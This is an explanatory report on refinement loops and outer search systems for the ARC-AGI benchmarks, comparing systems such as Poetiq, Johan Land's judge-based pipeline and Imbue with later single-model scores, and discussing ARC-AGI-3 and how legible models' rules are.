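ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A refinement loop repeatedly changes a program in response to feedback. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) also treats such loops as the defining theme of that year's contest.

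"Program" has a very broad meaning here. Berman's programs are English instructions and Pang's are Python, and both systems check these explicit rules on the seen examples. Two other systems refine an answer or a network's weights without producing a rule that a person can read. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's top paper prize, uses a network of 7 million parameters to improve a draft answer up to 16 times. CompressARC trains an even smaller network from scratch on a single task, and its "program" is the resulting set of weights. ARC Prize reports that these two systems score 45% and 20% respectively on ARC-AGI-1.

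Poetiq, a start-up, built the leading refinement system of late 2025 around existing language models. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* gives its stages as "generate > critique > refine > verify" and reports that the system audits its own answers. Those stages could apply to a program, a sentence or a grid, so a user can't tell from them whether an answer comes with an explicit rule. Users can check by inspecting the solver, which Poetiq has made public.

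The method works with more than one model. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq applied it to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But Poetiq has acknowledged that the solver is specialised for ARC, The Decoder reports.

By February 2026, base models had become much stronger. The AI company Imbue (2026) reports that its own evolutionary search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the public evaluation tasks from 88.1% to 95.1%. As with Poetiq, the score measures only whether the grids are correct, not whether a readable rule produced them.

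The table compares several systems with the models inside them. The last column gives the share of the model's failures that the system eliminated.

| System | Benchmark | Model alone, % | With system, % | Cost per task | Failures eliminated, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman, Python (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 14 | 53.6 | | 46 |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31 | 54 | $31 | 33 |
| Land, mostly GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9 | 72.9 | $39 | 42 |
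| Imbue, Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public | 88.1 | 95.1 | $9 | 59 |

The systems gained fewer points as the models improved, but they still eliminated a third or more of the remaining failures. The comparison is rough because the tasks and budgets differ, but it suggests that an outer search was still useful with better models, though less necessary. It could also be expensive. Poetiq's system cost about 38 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro alone, and Land's cost about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2.

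### Judges that read the explanations

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system that generates up to 29 answers to each ARC-AGI-2 task, 21 from GPT-5.2 and the others from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight answers come from grids written as text, ten from grids drawn as images, and eleven from Python programs that a model writes. If the early answers agree, the system stops after eight.

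Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads all the explanations, programs and output grids, then picks the two grids most likely to be correct. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its two permitted guesses.

The text prompt calls for an explanation detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct the solution, so the system produces rules in words. But it doesn't apply those rules to the seen examples, and the judges decide whether they are plausible. The system does run the programs, and in Land's own evaluation a model could test and repair its program while writing it, though the judges still made the final selection.

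Land had tried a judge that scored each explanation for logical consistency, but it failed because a logical explanation could still describe a rule that fitted only the given examples. Judges that read all the candidates together worked better. His public run had 167 test grids, and at least one candidate was right for 144 of them. Choosing the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges solved 127, and one more by combining parts of several wrong answers into a new grid.

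One of the recovered tasks involves stamping a pattern at marked positions. Twelve candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. Land says the judges recognised the one correct solution, but the printed explanation shows that the judge had not settled on a rule. It could not determine whether a stamp that crossed the border should disappear or appear in part, so it used one guess for each possibility, which is sensible when two guesses count.

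In another task, the seen examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Some candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers. Testing rules on the seen examples would not have helped, because those examples contain no walls.

Land's results extend the finding by Li and colleagues that different methods solve different tasks. Among the 130 test grids for which all 29 candidates ran, seven had a correct answer only from code, six only from images and two only from text. These totals are hard to compare because the methods had unequal numbers of candidates. But on a task that resembles looking through a magnifying lens, seven of the ten image candidates were right and all eleven programs were wrong, a difference too large to be explained by the unequal numbers.

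He also tried asking models to identify the pattern, describe the rule and then apply it. These prompts did worse on the hardest tasks. He suggests that the model spends effort on following the template, and that a fixed template makes the candidates more alike. He gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Berman's success with explicit instructions may be consistent with this, because his system tests many instructions and discards those that fail, whereas a template produces one untested rule. Stating a rule first may make a single attempt less accurate, but a search over many rules may more than make up for the loss.

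Land's system scored 76.1% on the public tasks, at $19.69 per task, and 72.9% on the semi-private set, at $38.99 per task. He had not used the semi-private set for development. He attributes part of the extra cost to failed calls that the system had to repeat. The official run also had no access to the tools that let GPT-5.2 test its code while writing it. Each score comes from one run. Because a full run cost about $2,400, he did not repeat the experiment without the images, the programs or the judges.

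### Models without an outer search

Single models soon passed these scores. In July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 Sol, without a system like Berman's or Land's around it, at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer entries in ARC Prize's *Results* are higher. The table gives percentages for some of the models listed in October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
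| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.8 |

On ARC-AGI-2, the top three models score far above Land's system and about the same as Imbue's. An outer search has little room left to improve their accuracy on this benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by acting, and the score takes into account how efficiently the player does so. Players must produce their own evidence, like the learners in Zendo and *FALSIFYBENCH*, instead of receiving examples chosen to convey the rule, as in ARC-AGI-2. The two skills can be very different, as the lower half of the table shows. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved more than three-quarters of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3.

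GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives its first ARC-AGI-3 score as 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test set-up. OpenAI enabled one setting that let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and another that compacted the record when it grew long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official set-up.

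A player that loses its reasoning between moves also loses the hypotheses it was testing and has to infer them again from what happened. The improvement suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was using something from its earlier reasoning. This could have been a general rule, a plan for the current level or just a record of failed moves, and the scores don't show which.

Whether a score counts as the model's own also depends on the set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings available to every customer fair, but not software built around the benchmark. By that standard, if a company moves search or memory into its product, the result counts as the model's score.

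### Search inside the reasoning

Reasoning models may perform something like hypothesis search within a single response. When o1 appeared in 2024, ARC Prize described it as a working example of search over informal language. Some of this was conjecture, since OpenAI had released few details. A year later, ARC Prize pointed to passages in which models proposed a pattern, found that it failed and tried another. In one, QwQ 32B suggests that each input row might appear three times in the output, then questions how that fits with the other rows.

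More reasoning generally goes with higher scores. In the early 2026 results that Land reprints, GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its "high" setting and 52.9% at "x-high". At that time, however, an outer search could still score higher than longer reasoning, and at a lower price. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length than Gemini 3 Pro, scored 45.1% at $77 per task. Poetiq's system, which ran an outer search with Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% for less than half that price.

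The length of a model's reasoning is a poor measure of how much it searched. ARC Prize reports a task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think solved with 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro can't have written out and tested many rules in 96 tokens. It may have recognised the pattern almost immediately, as the transduction network of Li and colleagues must do.

Training on similar puzzles could make such recognition more common. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the digits, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is well represented in what the model learned. It believes this helps models solve the tasks, but can't tell by how much. Part of the rise in single-model scores may therefore come from models needing less search, rather than doing more of it internally.

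Under either explanation, the rule is hard for a reader to find. If the model recognised the answer, it may never have written a rule down. If it searched, the rule is among abandoned hypotheses in a text that can be as long as a book. The model can summarise its rule at the end, but it may have chosen the grid before the rule, as with o3 on ConceptARC.

Berman's system leaves a much clearer record, with the text of each instruction, the grids it produced and its score on the seen examples. A user of a single model could recover part of this record by asking for the rule and having a fresh copy of the model apply it without the examples. If the fresh copy produced the same grid, the rule was enough to produce the answer, but the first copy may not have used it.
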